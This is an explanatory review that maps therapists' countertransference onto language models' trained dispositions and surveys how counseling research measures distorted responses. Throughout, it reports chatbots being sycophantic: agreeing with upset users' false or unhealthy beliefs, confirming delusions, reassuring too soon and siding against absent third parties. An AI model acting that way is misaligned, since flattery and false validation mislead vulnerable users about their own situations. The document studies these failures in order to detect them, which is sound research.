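# Detecting and correcting a language model's own distortions in emotional conversations

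## Countertransference and its possible counterpart in language models

In psychotherapy, countertransference is a therapist's reactions to a client that come at least partly from the therapist's own conflicts, needs or habits. Counseling researchers have studied for decades how these reactions distort a therapist's judgment and what helps therapists keep them from harming the therapy. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, also have dispositions, which are stable tendencies from training to respond in certain ways across many conversations. Some of these, such as agreeing too readily or soothing too soon, matter most when the user is upset.

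*Therapist Perspectives on Countertransference* (Hayes, McCracken and colleagues, 1998) describes a therapist who was about to get married while treating a client whose own marriage was in trouble. Over twelve sessions, the therapist kept encouraging the client to stay with her husband. When the client brought up conflict at home, the therapist focused on how the client could communicate better, and often advised her to accept her husband more fully. "Marriage is wonderful. It will all work out fine in the end," the therapist told an interviewer after one session.

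A model can make a similar mistake because of its training rather than its personal life. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her husband has been reading her messages again, that they fought about it, and that she now thinks she overreacted and should apologize. If training has disposed the model to agree and comfort, it might reply that looking at her own part in the fight shows real maturity, and offer to draft the apology. The reply is warm, but it accepts her account of who was at fault, even though the word "again" hints at a pattern that a careful listener would ask about. A reply is distorted, in this sense, when the model's disposition moves it away from what the user's situation calls for. When the distortion consists of agreement or praise, researchers call it sycophancy.

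Many people now take such matters to a chatbot. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. A survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with language models, and that half of that group talk through personal problems or feelings with AI. These conversations are still a small part of chatbot use. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a classification of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. This is compatible with the survey figures, which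 count people rather than messages, because someone who mostly asks a chatbot about spreadsheets may also write to it once about a divorce.

### From obstacle to source of information

Sigmund Freud introduced the term "countertransference" in 1909 to describe the emotional difficulties Carl Jung was having with a patient, according to *Clinicians' Emotional Reactions toward Patients with Depressive Symptoms in Mood Disorders* (Stefana, Fusar-Poli and colleagues, 2022). Freud defined it narrowly as the analyst's unconscious response to the patient's transference, meaning the feelings the patient had carried over from earlier relationships onto the analyst. He thought it arose from the analyst's own unresolved conflicts and interfered with the analysis. *Countertransference feelings and personality disorders* (Breivik, Wilberg and colleagues, 2020) summarizes his remedy as more analysis for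 the analyst.

Around 1950, several analysts, including Heinrich Racker and Paula Heimann, came to see countertransference very differently. They defined it broadly as everything a therapist feels toward a patient, consciously or not, and thought those feelings carried information. A therapist who notices growing irritation, for example, may be learning how other people react to this patient.

If every reaction is countertransference, as the broad view holds, the word no longer separates a therapist's sadness at a sad story from a therapist's private reasons for changing the subject. *Understanding Therapists' Experiences With Countertransference* (Kara, 2020) describes the integrative definition that Charles Gelso and Jeffrey Hayes offered in 2007 as the favored one today. On this definition, countertransference occurs when a therapist's unresolved conflicts and vulnerabilities, past or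 present, influence the therapist's thoughts, feelings, behavior or bodily sensations toward a client. Something the client does may set the reaction off, and the therapist may be unaware of it. The definition is useful for finding distortions because a reaction qualifies only if part of it traces back to the therapist. Much the same question about causes arises with a model's reply.

### Hayes's five parts

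In 1995 Hayes proposed a scheme for analyzing countertransference that has five components. *Origins* are the therapist's areas of unresolved conflict. *Triggers* are events in therapy that touch on those conflicts, such as a topic the client raises. *Manifestations* are the thoughts, feelings and behaviors that follow. *Effects* are how the manifestations help or hinder the therapy. *Management factors* are the therapist's practices and qualities that regulate the reactions or put them to use.

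One therapist in the 1998 study had lost her mother within the previous year (origin), and her client's mother was dying (trigger). The therapist had found information about death helpful in her own recovery and assumed the client would too, so she dealt with the coming loss in a mostly instructive, intellectual way (manifestation). She also prized independence, which her client lacked, and Hayes and colleagues thought she was too engrossed in that value to connect with the client (effect). Such origins can also help a client. A therapist with a strong need to nurture drew on it to stay patient and supportive. Another therapist, a father who worried about his children's safety, immediately understood a client's fear that she could not protect hers.

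The study drew on 127 interviews, each conducted right after a session, with eight psychologists whom colleagues had picked out as experts. In 101 of the sessions (80%), the therapist described a reaction and traced it to an unresolved conflict. Hayes and colleagues consider that figure too low because it leaves out reactions that neither the therapists nor the interviewers noticed. They also concede that the parts of countertransference they found match a theory Hayes already held, so their expectations may have shaped the findings.

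The interviews contained nothing that the researchers could classify as effects or management, two of the scheme's five parts. Kiakos, Bourquin-Sachse and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring physicians' emotional reactions to suicidal patients*, applied the same scheme to interviews with six physicians in Montreal and also found no passages on effects, and very few on management. They read Hayes as counting any reaction as countertransference, which is broader than the definition in the 1998 study. The physicians could describe their impulses. One said that his first reaction was usually "to help, to give hope", and that he wanted to tell the patient not to worry. But a physician who gives such reassurance probably can't easily tell how it affects the patient.

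### How a model comes to have dispositions

In pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, developers have the model predict the next token (a word or part of one) across enormous collections of text and adjust its internal weights to improve the predictions. The resulting model has no settled manner of its own and can continue a sermon, a support-group post or a quarrel in the voice of whoever seems to be writing.

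Post-training, the further training that turns the predictor into an assistant, supplies one. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model, which means training it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, here conversations in which an assistant answers well. Then they collect ratings. A person sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. A separate reward model learns to give each reply a score, r, so that the gap between two scores predicts the pick:

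P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The developers then adjust the language model toward replies with high scores, with a penalty for changing too much from the original model. Many laboratories use a model judge for part of the rating. A model judge is a language model that scores another model's replies against written criteria.

A slight preference among raters can become a strong one in the model. Suppose raters choose a comforting, agreeable reply to a distressed message over a more questioning one 60% of the time. By the formula, the agreeable reply scores about 0.405 higher. If the model was at first equally likely to write either, its optimum under a penalty of weight β favors the agreeable reply by odds of e^(0.405/β) to 1. With β at 0.1, those odds are nearly 60 to 1, so the model would write the agreeable reply about 98% of the time, even though raters preferred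 the questioning one 40% of the time. Real training stops short of this optimum and involves far more than two possible replies, so these numbers are only illustrative. But the amplification is real, and it applies to any preference raters share, including one formed by judging replies on the spot without learning how the user fared later.

Models from different developers have different habits. *Move by Move* (2026) put several of them in the clinician's role in therapy conversations and classified the moves they made. All of them tended to ask questions, but GPT also had a strong tendency to plan actions for the patient, which the others lacked. Whether this disposition distorted a particular reply depends on whether the patient needed a plan.

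Post-training also gives the model a default persona, or character to play in conversation, which is a helpful assistant. The model can still play many other characters it learned in pretraining, and it may move away from the default during a conversation without being asked to. Researchers call this persona drift.

Tendencies like these leave traces in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for every token it reads or writes. A direction is a pattern in the activations that goes with one trait, emotion or persona. One common way to find a direction is to average the activations over replies that show the trait and subtract the average over replies that do not. For activations h and a direction v, the projection h·v / |v| measures how strongly the pattern is present. Researchers have found directions for various emotions, and one called the Assistant Axis that separates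 the default assistant from the other characters a model can play.

### The scheme applied to a model

In a language model, training takes the place of a therapist's past as the origin of habits. It is easier to study in one respect, because a laboratory can change the ratings, train the model again and see whether a habit goes away.

In a language model, the trigger is emotional disclosure, such as a user mentioning that they are frightened, ashamed or bereaved. The therapists in the 1998 study reacted to particular topics and to strong emotion, especially clients' anger. A chatbot usually receives both as text, so a tester can send the same factual question with and without the disclosure and compare the answers. Therapy doesn't allow such a controlled comparison, because no two clients differ by only one sentence.

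Hayes and colleagues found that most manifestations of countertransference either drew the therapist closer to the client or pushed the two apart. Sycophancy and early comfort resemble the reactions that draw the therapist closer. *Improving the physician-patient relationship utilizing psychodynamic psychology*, a primer for health professionals, similarly warns that a physician with intense positive feelings toward a patient may reassure wrongly, for instance by telling someone who has not taken their medication that there is no problem. A stock paragraph with a helpline number may create distance, as may a numbered list of facts about grief, which is close to what the bereaved therapist offered. Another therapist, who had trouble with other people's anger, "subtly undercut" his client's anger by thanking her for sharing it, and chatbots also often thank people for sharing. Persona drift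 fits this division less neatly, since a model that leaves its default character could become either more intimate or more remote.

The effects of a model's distortions on users can't be measured from its text or activations, so they require a separate study of users. Even a good study may not isolate the effects of the distortions. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The longer break reduced loneliness modestly and increased the time people spent socializing. But 84.4% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity, so the result concerns AI use as a whole, and we can learn little from it about distorted replies to people in distress.

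In Hayes's scheme, therapists are largely responsible for managing their own countertransference, through supervision, personal therapy and reviewing recorded sessions. Managing any counterpart in a language model falls mostly to other people, who can write instructions, alter the model's activations while it runs, or retrain it.

### Where the analogy fails

A model has no personal history. One of the eight therapists reacted to a client who looked like his ex-wife and had the same occupation, and a different client would not have set off that reaction. Every copy of a model runs on the same weights, so its habits appear wherever the trigger does. This makes them easier to catch by sampling many conversations, and more consequential if nobody samples. Gelso and Hayes defined countertransference in terms of the therapist's unresolved conflicts and vulnerabilities, but a trained habit requires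 neither and can come from a 60% preference among raters. Strictly speaking, then, a model has a disposition rather than countertransference.

Another difference is that a therapist can still be angry from one session when the next begins, whereas a model carries nothing into a new conversation unless the product adds saved notes. The model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while people use it, and it computes each reply from the text it receives, which consists of the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any saved notes. Within a single conversation, systems commonly store activations from earlier text to avoid recomputing them, and it is an open question whether anything in those activations is comparable to a mood.

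The transcript persists between turns and includes the model's own earlier replies. In *Move by Move*, models that continued a conversation begun by a human clinician worked on patients' skills about as often as the human clinicians did. When models played both therapist and patient from the start, that kind of work nearly disappeared. The simulated patients may account for some of the change. Still, a model that has soothed a user for ten turns writes its next reply with those turns in its context, and that alone could keep a distortion going without any inner state to sustain it.

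The broad view of the 1950s depends on the therapist having feelings, because it treats them as the therapist's instrument. Researchers can study a model's distorted replies without assuming that the model has feelings. Even in therapists, behavior does not always follow feeling. Stefana and colleagues describe a project in which trained outsiders rated 639 recorded sessions with 100 depressed patients, using one measure for what happened in the session and another for the therapist's emotional reactions. The project led the researchers to hypothesize that a therapist's emotional reactions and behavior are very different things. A therapist may be irritated and behave well, or be fond of a client and give bad advice, and the behavior is what reaches the client. Raters can score a model's replies in the same way, whether or not any feeling lies behind them.

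## How counseling researchers measure countertransference

Counseling researchers measure countertransference in three main ways. Supervisors or outside observers rate what a therapist did in a session, therapists report what they felt toward a client, and researchers show therapists films of actors playing clients to compare how different therapists respond to the same person.

### Rating what the therapist did

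The Inventory of Countertransference Behavior lists 21 things a therapist might do in a session. A supervisor scores each item from 1 (the therapist did this to little or no extent) to 5 (to a great extent). Friedman and Gelso (2000) describe how they built the inventory in *The development of the inventory of countertransference behavior*. Eleven experts judged each item to be at least somewhat an expression of countertransference, and 126 supervisors used the items to rate their trainees' counseling sessions.

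Dadlani (2010) prints the full list in *Countertransference Behavior and Alliance Quality as a Function of Therapist Self-Insight*. Some items describe hostility or withdrawal, such as "rejected the client" and "frequently changed the topic." Others describe too much warmth or help, such as "befriended the patient," "oversupported the patient," and "seemed to agree too often with the patient," the last of which is close to a definition of sycophancy.

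To score that item, a supervisor needs some idea of how often the therapist should have agreed, which the scale doesn't provide. Dadlani met with each therapist and supervisor and discussed the items as departures from the therapist's usual behavior. That gives raters a reference point, but they would still miss a therapist who agrees too much with everyone. A tester who compared a model's reply only with the same model's typical replies would have the same problem, because the model's dispositions shape its typical replies too.

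Many therapists no longer have a supervisor, so a later team adapted the inventory for outside observers. They wrote an explanation and examples of therapist behavior for each of the 21 items. Two groups of observers then used the new form reliably to rate sessions from four therapist-client pairs, working from recordings and transcripts. In Brazil, three raters who trained for 15 hours on a Portuguese translation reached an agreement of 0.72, where 1 is perfect.

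Besides agreement between raters, reliability includes internal consistency, which is how closely the items of a scale rise and fall together. It is usually measured with alpha or omega, which normally fall between 0 and 1, and researchers often want at least 0.7. Friedman and Gelso originally obtained 0.74 for the positive subscale (the warm items) and 0.81 for the negative one. Dadlani, with only eight therapists, obtained about 0.62 and 0.77. In *Therapist's Assessment of Their Patient's Session-Level Emotional Processes*, Stefana, Ünver and colleagues (2025) had 151 clinicians rate themselves on the inventory and obtained 0.66 and 0.68.

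If k items have an average correlation of r with one another, and vary about equally, then

alpha = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With about ten items in each subscale, a value of 0.66 corresponds to an average correlation between items of only 0.16. The full inventory reached 0.81 in the same 2025 sample, but nearly all of the improvement comes from its greater length, since 21 items reach 0.81 with an average correlation of 0.17.

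A low value may mean that the raters are careless, the items are unclear, or the behaviors are separate habits. A therapist who befriends clients doesn't necessarily talk too much or give too much advice, and a total score doesn't show which of these habits the therapist has. Someone testing a model for several distortions should therefore look at the score for each one before adding them up.

### Why befriending a client counts as a distortion

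Friedman and Gelso had expected the items to fall into two groups, overinvolvement and underinvolvement. They ran a factor analysis, which looks for items that tend to be rated highly together, and found two groups that they thought were better described as positive and negative countertransference. "Positive" means only that the behavior appears friendly, not that it helps.

In Dadlani's account, both kinds of countertransference are forms of avoidance. A therapist who talks at length about his own divorce looks very involved with a client who is going through one, but he has moved the conversation away from her experience and may be talking to settle his own anxiety. Criticizing a client keeps a painful subject at a distance, and reassuring her before she has finished describing it can do the same.

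The claim that excess warmth does harm rests more on theory than on evidence. Dadlani reviews a study in which eight therapists recalled impasses that had ended a therapy. When the client left early, the therapists had often felt "drawn in" to care for and rescue the client. In another interview study, a therapist admired a patient for doing things the therapist couldn't do himself, and came to believe that he had left the patient too little room to express negative feelings. These are therapists' own explanations of what went wrong, and they don't show how often therapists feel just as protective in treatments that go well.

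Ligiéro and Gelso collected ratings from 50 trainee therapists and their supervisors in 2002. When supervisors saw more negative countertransference, both they and the trainees described a weaker working alliance (the bond between therapist and client and their agreement about what they are trying to do). When supervisors saw more positive countertransference, only the supervisors described a weaker bond. Dadlani concludes that therapists have more trouble noticing the harm their own excess support does. That could be right, and it would be worrying for anyone who relies on self-reports from therapists or models. However, the supervisors rated both the behavior and the bond, so a supervisor who thought poorly of a trainee may have marked the trainee down on both.

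### Asking therapists what they felt

Therapists use the 79-item Countertransference Questionnaire, also called the Therapist Response Questionnaire, to rate statements about their reactions to one patient. Its developers surveyed 181 psychologists and psychiatrists and found eight groups of reactions: overwhelmed, helpless, positive, overinvolved, sexualized, disengaged, parental, and criticized. Internal consistency ranged from 0.75 for the overinvolved group to 0.90 for the overwhelmed one.

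Zeeck, Gruteser and colleagues (2025) give sample items from the questionnaire in *Countertransference in the treatment of patients with eating disorders*. A disengaged therapist would agree with "I feel bored in session with him/her," and an overinvolved one with "I end sessions overtime with him/her more than with my other patients." The questionnaire follows the broad view of countertransference, so a high score doesn't show that the therapist did anything wrong. For example, a therapist can want to protect a patient because the patient is in danger.

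The developers worried that the eight groups might reflect what psychoanalytically trained clinicians had learned to expect, so they removed everyone with that orientation. They found the same eight groups among the remaining 108 clinicians. Selection bias is harder to rule out, because the task required three to four hours and only about 10% of the clinicians they approached took part.

The Feeling Word Checklist is quicker. The therapist reads a list of words such as "happy," "irritated," "warm" and "bored," and marks how strongly each applied. Brøsholen, Ulberg and colleagues (2022), in *Therapists' Emotional Responses in Individual Therapy with Depressed Adolescents*, tried a 28-word version that takes about five minutes. They grouped the answers into four subscales: inadequate (internal consistency 0.71), confident (0.81), motherly (0.76) and disengaged (0.67). Their 174 completed checklists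 came from 11 therapists treating 62 patients, so the answers were far from independent.

Versions of the checklist have had from 12 to 58 words, and researchers haven't agreed on the best one. Even a plain word can be hard to interpret. In the Brøsholen data, therapists who felt "neutral" also tended to feel cold, aloof and uninterested. In some earlier studies, "neutral" was associated with positive feelings, perhaps because therapists of some schools consider neutrality the proper professional attitude.

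The 2025 study of 151 clinicians also used the Clinician Affective Response scale, a newer 15-item measure that separates two kinds of warmth. The "positive engagement" items cover appreciation, comfort and interest in the work, while the "enmeshed" items cover the wish to give love, protect the patient and act on the patient's behalf. The same distinction is useful for judging a model's replies, because a developer who reduces all warmth to stop overprotective answers would also remove warmth that users need.

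The wording of a questionnaire can considerably change the feelings clinicians report. Zeeck and colleagues reviewed 18 quantitative studies of clinicians' reactions to patients with eating disorders and found that only five used validated questionnaires. Before 2000, researchers mostly asked about such patients in general. In one study, 87% of 90 professionals reported frustration and 63% anger. In later studies with validated questionnaires, therapists answered questions about particular patients they had treated recently, and their answers were mostly warm. Treatment for eating disorders also improved over those years, so the change in wording can't explain all of the difference. Still, therapists who complain about a type of patient may feel quite differently about a particular patient they have treated.

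Therapists may also leave out feelings they aren't proud of. *Rethinking treatment failures* reports questionnaire results from 59 Italian psychotherapists. The counts suggest that each therapist was categorized by their strongest reaction. Of the 59, 23 were mainly helpless and 19 mainly parental, while none were mainly overinvolved, sexualized or disengaged. It may be that no therapist reacted mainly in those last three ways, or some may not have reported it, since helplessness is much easier to admit than boredom or attraction. Roffman (2005), in *Predictors of Supervisor Ability to Detect Supervisee Countertransference Toward a Bisexual Client*, cites a study of trainees' sexual attraction to clients in which only half had told their supervisors about it.

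### Sessions with a filmed client

In a typical laboratory study, a counselor watches a film of an actor playing a client. The film stops at set points, and the counselor answers aloud as if the client were in the room. Every counselor in a condition sees the same film, so differences between their answers must come from the counselors.

Coders then classify the answers using the Avoidance Index, a coding system from 1960. Answers that encourage the client to go on include asking for more detail, paraphrasing, naming a feeling and expressing approval. Answers that discourage the client from going on count as avoidance, and these include changing the subject, criticizing, staying silent, ignoring a feeling and misnaming a feeling. The counselor's score is the share of answers coded as avoidance.

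This index is a poor measure of sycophancy because it counts agreeing with the client as approval. A counselor who agreed with everything the client said would receive the best possible score.

*Countertransference Reactions to Lesbian Clients* (Gelso et al., 1995) used the filmed-client method with 67 counselors. Some counselors watched an actress play a lesbian client and the others watched her play a heterosexual one. In both cases she talked about sexual problems in a stable relationship, and each counselor responded at eight points. The researchers also measured the counselors' homophobia and looked for countertransference in their behavior, feelings and thinking.

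Researchers study counselors' thinking by testing their recall, for example by asking how many sexual words the client used. They assume that people misremember material that touches their own conflicts. Roffman points out that this measure is hard to fake. Counselors who want to appear unprejudiced can choose kind words, but they can't give the right count unless they know it.

Gelso and colleagues predicted more countertransference toward the lesbian client but didn't find it on average. However, among counselors who saw the lesbian client, those with higher homophobia scores were more avoidant. Female counselors also had more trouble than male counselors recalling what the lesbian client talked about, while men and women did equally well with the heterosexual client.

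A researcher who had compared only the averages would have concluded that the client's sexual orientation made no difference. The design that avoids this mistake can be written as an equation:

avoidance = a + b·H + c·L + d·(H × L)

H is the counselor's homophobia score, and L is 1 for the lesbian client and 0 for the heterosexual one. Each additional point of homophobia changes avoidance by b with the heterosexual client and by b + d with the lesbian client. The quantity of interest is the interaction, d, because it measures how much more the counselor's homophobia affects avoidance when the client is lesbian.

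Testers can apply the same method to language models. Before comparing replies with and without emotional disclosure, they can measure each model's disposition in ordinary conversations, then check whether disclosure has a larger effect on models with a stronger disposition. Averaging over all models could hide a large problem in a few of them, just as averaging over all counselors hid avoidance by the more homophobic ones.

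Interactions are hard to detect in small samples, though. If the 67 counselors were split evenly and homophobia had no correlation with avoidance of the heterosexual client, its correlation with avoidance of the lesbian client would have to be nearly 0.5 for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual test. Many real effects in psychology are smaller than that, so mixed results are not surprising. By 2006, four of six studies had partly supported the idea that a counselor's unresolved issues and a client's characteristics combine to produce countertransference.

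An experiment that year also had a negative result. Sixty-six counselors and trainees filled in a questionnaire about masculinity and, about a week later, watched a man describe his marriage and depression. In one film he was reserved, competitive and the family's provider. In the other he was openly emotional and stayed at home with his children. The experiment found no interaction between the counselors' views of masculinity and the type of client. But only one of the 66 scored on the traditional side of the questionnaire's midpoint, so the experiment could hardly have shown how traditional counselors react to an untraditional man. A test of models would fail in the same way if all the models were about equally sycophantic.

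The researchers also asked the counselors how stressful they had found the session. Counselors who felt less able to handle their own reactions and value conflicts avoided the client more, and those who felt more threatened or upset took longer to answer. Together, the stress measures explained 16% of the variation in avoidance. The researchers took this as support for a theory that stress leads to countertransference. But the counselors answered the stress questions after responding to the film, so the experiment can't show whether stress led to avoidance or resulted from it. A counselor who had just changed the subject three times may have lost confidence because of it.

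In 1982, Peabody and Gelso used taped clients to study how countertransference relates to empathy. According to Dadlani's summary, trainees who were more open to their countertransference feelings were less likely to withdraw from a seductive female client. The study had only 20 trainees, so this result is suggestive at best.

Another limitation, which matters a great deal for chatbots, is that a filmed client follows the script whatever the counselor says. If a counselor is slightly too agreeable, the client never becomes more certain in response, so the counselor never has to decide whether to agree with a stronger claim. The design therefore works well for finding a biased reply but not for finding a conversation that goes wrong gradually. Avoidance was also rare in the 2006 experiment, at 5% of responses, and counselors may behave better than usual when they know researchers are recording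 them.

### When raters disagree

Dadlani had eight trainees rate themselves on the behavior inventory after their fifth, sixth and seventh sessions with a client, and had their supervisors rate them after watching full recordings of the same sessions. The trainees reported more countertransference than their supervisors did. On the positive subscale, their self-ratings averaged 16.8 and their supervisors' ratings averaged 14.6. Dadlani had expected the supervisors to report more, since therapists are supposed to be partly unaware of their countertransference.

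The trainees may have known when their friendliness toward a particular client was unusual, while the supervisors took it for ordinary inexperience. Supervisors may also prefer not to find too many faults in people they are training. Or the trainees may have misunderstood the items; therapists who worked mainly in a cognitive-behavioral way said they had trouble filling in the form. With only eight trainees, the difference could also be due to chance, and Dadlani found no statistically significant differences in the study.

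Therapists whom supervisors considered more self-aware reported more countertransference. If that pattern holds in larger samples, a high self-report score might partly reflect how observant the therapist is, and researchers who ranked therapists by these scores would penalize the more observant ones.

In the study of depressed adolescents, therapists who felt more motherly toward a patient rated the working alliance as stronger, with a correlation of 0.44. The patients' own ratings had no significant correlation with the therapists' motherly feelings, and only a weak correlation, 0.22, with the therapists' ratings. At least for these eleven therapists, a sense of warm connection was poor evidence that the patient felt the same.

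Researchers can test raters by having them score a session that experts have already scored. Roffman wrote and recorded a 20-minute session in which a heterosexual counselor showed countertransference toward a bisexual client. Five experts scored the recording on the behavior inventory, and then 47 supervisors did the same. Roffman judged each supervisor's accuracy by how close they came to the experts' average.

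Roffman expected supervisors with more negative attitudes toward bisexual people to overlook the counselor's mistakes, but they were more accurate about negative countertransference. Nearly everyone in the sample had little prejudice, so this may not apply to strongly prejudiced supervisors. The method is more useful than the result because developers who use a model to score replies can check it the same way, by having people score a set of conversations first and seeing where the model's scores differ from theirs.

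### Separating the therapist's share from the client's

Even a perfectly reliable rating of behavior doesn't show what caused it. Dadlani notes that when a supervisor rates a therapist as having given too much advice, the rating doesn't show whether something in the session set off a reaction in the therapist. The therapist may have given so much advice because the client kept asking for it.

Studies of real therapy usually make this worse, because they collect data on only one patient per therapist. The 181 clinicians who helped to develop the Countertransference Questionnaire each reported on a single patient, as did the 151 clinicians in the 2025 study. If a therapist in such a study feels protective, the cause could be the therapist, the patient, or the combination of the two, and no statistical method can separate these causes when each therapist is observed with only one patient.

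When different therapists react alike to similar patients, the patients probably contribute to the reaction. In one study using the Countertransference Questionnaire, therapists of 13 patients with narcissistic personality disorder tended to report anger, dread and feeling devalued. But the same therapists made the diagnoses, and a therapist who feels devalued by a patient may be quicker to diagnose narcissism.

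A cleaner answer would require every therapist to treat every client. Researchers could then write the behavior of therapist i with client j as

behavior = average + therapist i + client j + (i with j) + error

The therapist term would measure a therapist's habits with all clients, and the client term would measure what a client brings out in all therapists. The pair term would measure a therapist's reactions that are specific to one client, and researchers would need repeated sessions to separate it from error. A client can't have the same first session with fifty therapists, and filmed clients only approximate this. But a tester can send the same opening message to many language models, many times each, and repeat this with hundreds of different messages.

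## Deciding what an undistorted reply would be

Even with thousands of replies to the same message, a tester needs some idea of what a good reply would be to tell which ones are distorted. That idea can come from a checkable fact, clinicians' judgment, or what human therapists do at the same point in a conversation.

### Checkable facts

Distortion is easiest to test for when a message contains a claim that is plainly true or false. Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will cure their flu. Flu is a viral infection, so a reply that agrees is wrong whether the user is calm or terrified. If a model corrects the calm user but agrees with the terrified one, the user's fear has made its reply less accurate.

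People also agree with each other more when a judgment is close to a fact. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, generated 4,200 conversations between six models and a language model playing a user in growing distress. In some of them the user also held a delusion, such as that the chatbot was sentient. Human annotators scored a sample of the replies. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The annotators reached 0.77 on whether a reply confirmed a delusion and 0.88 on whether it directed the user toward help. They reached only 0.40 on whether it validated the user's emotions and 0.27 on whether it dismissed them.

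Most of what upset people tell a chatbot can't be checked against facts. For example, no reference work can settle whether a woman overreacted to her husband reading her messages. Even when a clear fact rules out agreeing with the user, it doesn't determine what to say instead. Aquilina and colleagues note that psychiatrists acknowledge the distress a delusion causes without endorsing the delusion, and question it only cautiously because a patient may become defensive.

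### The judgment of clinicians

For *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (2025), Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues spent 18 months observing seven peer counselors who were trying to turn language models into therapists. The counselors wrote instructions for the models based on cognitive behavioral therapy, which works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. They tried the models on themselves in 110 sessions and met weekly to discuss what went wrong. Three licensed psychologists separately reviewed 27 simulated sessions, in which a model answered real clients' messages from published conversations.

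The researchers used these comments to draw up a list of 15 ethical violations under five headings: ignoring the client's context, poor collaboration, deceptive empathy, unfair discrimination, and poor handling of safety and crises. The item closest to sycophancy is "validates unhealthy beliefs." In one session, a client felt that she was a burden and that her father wished she had never been born. The model restated this and added, "that's quite a heavy burden for you to bear yourself." All three psychologists objected that the response had reinforced the belief instead of challenging it.

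A test based on facts would have missed this, since nobody in the conversation knows what the father wishes. But the psychologists' verdict is open to dispute, because the model had called it a "feeling" that her father "might" wish this, and many therapists would consider that an ordinary reflection of what a client has said. The list also doesn't estimate how common each kind of fault is in current models. The newest models the counselors used were from 2024, and all three psychologists followed the ethics code of one country.

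In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025), 17 licensed therapists answered two scripted clients by text. They then commented on three chatbots' answers to the same messages, without knowing which chatbot had written which. They liked the chatbots' empathy but thought the chatbots gave advice too quickly and asked too few questions first. One client was caught between his girlfriend and his family. The chatbot Pi told him it was unfortunate that she had "reacted with anger and threats" and that he deserved someone who respected him. One therapist called this unfair to the girlfriend because the chatbot knew so little about what had happened.

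The therapists did not always agree. When the chatbot Replika told the other client that they seemed to have symptoms of social anxiety, half of the therapists liked the phrasing and half worried that it sounded like a diagnosis.

Clinicians can disagree widely about the quality of a reply. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 model replies on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. They estimated that real differences between the replies accounted for a share of 0.087 to 0.295 of the variation in single ratings, depending on the quality. The usual minimum is 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide than about replies on attention deficit disorder.

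In interviews, one psychiatrist said they always asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. The third stressed cultural context, and gave high marks for "boundaries" only if the reply explicitly said it came from an AI. As a result, the third gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5 on boundaries. When the first psychiatrist gave a 4, the third nearly always gave a 2, so averaging their scores produces a 3 that reflects neither psychiatrist's judgment.

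Clinicians seem to agree more when the questions are narrower. Those who coded crisis replies for five concrete behaviors reached an agreement of 0.775, according to Sentio's *Original Research* (2025), from a family therapy program in California. The replies and the statistic differ from those of Jafari and colleagues, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But the contrast fits what Aquilina and colleagues found, and suggests asking clinicians "Does this reply accept that the girlfriend made threats?" rather than "How good is this reply?"

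Developers rely on clinicians too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's "desired behavior". That figure depends on how the company and its experts defined the term, and the psychiatrists in the Jafari study would probably have given three different definitions.

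### What human therapists do

A tester can avoid some of these disputes by counting what therapists do. Across the two scripted clients in the Scholich study, therapists asked for more detail an average of 6.6 times, compared with 3.4 for the chatbots. The chatbots made more suggestions (7.4 versus 3.0) and reassured the client more often (1.6 times versus 0.2).

However, the chatbots also wrote 3.6 times as many words. Per thousand words, they made fewer suggestions than the therapists but still reassured about twice as often. So the extra advice may come largely from their tendency to write long replies, but length doesn't explain the extra reassurance as well.

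*Move by Move* makes a more detailed comparison with newer models. Psychologists helped define ten "moves" that a therapist can make, each identified by what a turn does rather than how it is worded. For example, a question that tests a rigid belief counts as a challenge. One turn can contain several moves.

Five other psychologists then independently labeled 868 therapist turns from 19 transcripts of CBT and related therapies. To compare two psychologists' labels for the same turn, the researchers used

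distance = 1 − (labels both chose) / (labels either chose)

If one psychologist marks a question and a reflection, and the other marks only the question, they share one label out of two, so the distance is 0.5. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the average distance to the distance expected by chance. It averaged 0.627 over the ten pairs of psychologists. A model judge averaged 0.644 with the same five psychologists, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

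Agreement varied widely between moves. The psychologists reached 0.71 on questions but only 0.34 on challenges, where the judge reached 0.47. The low agreement on challenges is a serious weakness for studying sycophancy, since an overly agreeable model would presumably avoid challenging the user.

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra real sessions up to the point where the clinician spoke, and had each model write the next turn. The table gives the percentage of turns that contained each move, averaged over the three models.

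| Move | What the therapist does | Clinicians | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | asks for information or meaning | 27.4 | 64.4 |
| Shared understanding | reflects, paraphrases or validates | 56.6 | 18.2 |
| Skill building | teaches or rehearses a skill | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Psychoeducation | explains how something works in general | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Action planning | works out a concrete next step | 4.3 | 4.9 |
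| Challenge | tests a belief or points out a discrepancy | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Interpretation | suggests a new cause or pattern | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Goal setting | agrees on what to work on | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Process alignment | checks or repairs how they work together | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Support for change | strengthens hope or readiness to change | 1.8 | 0.5 |

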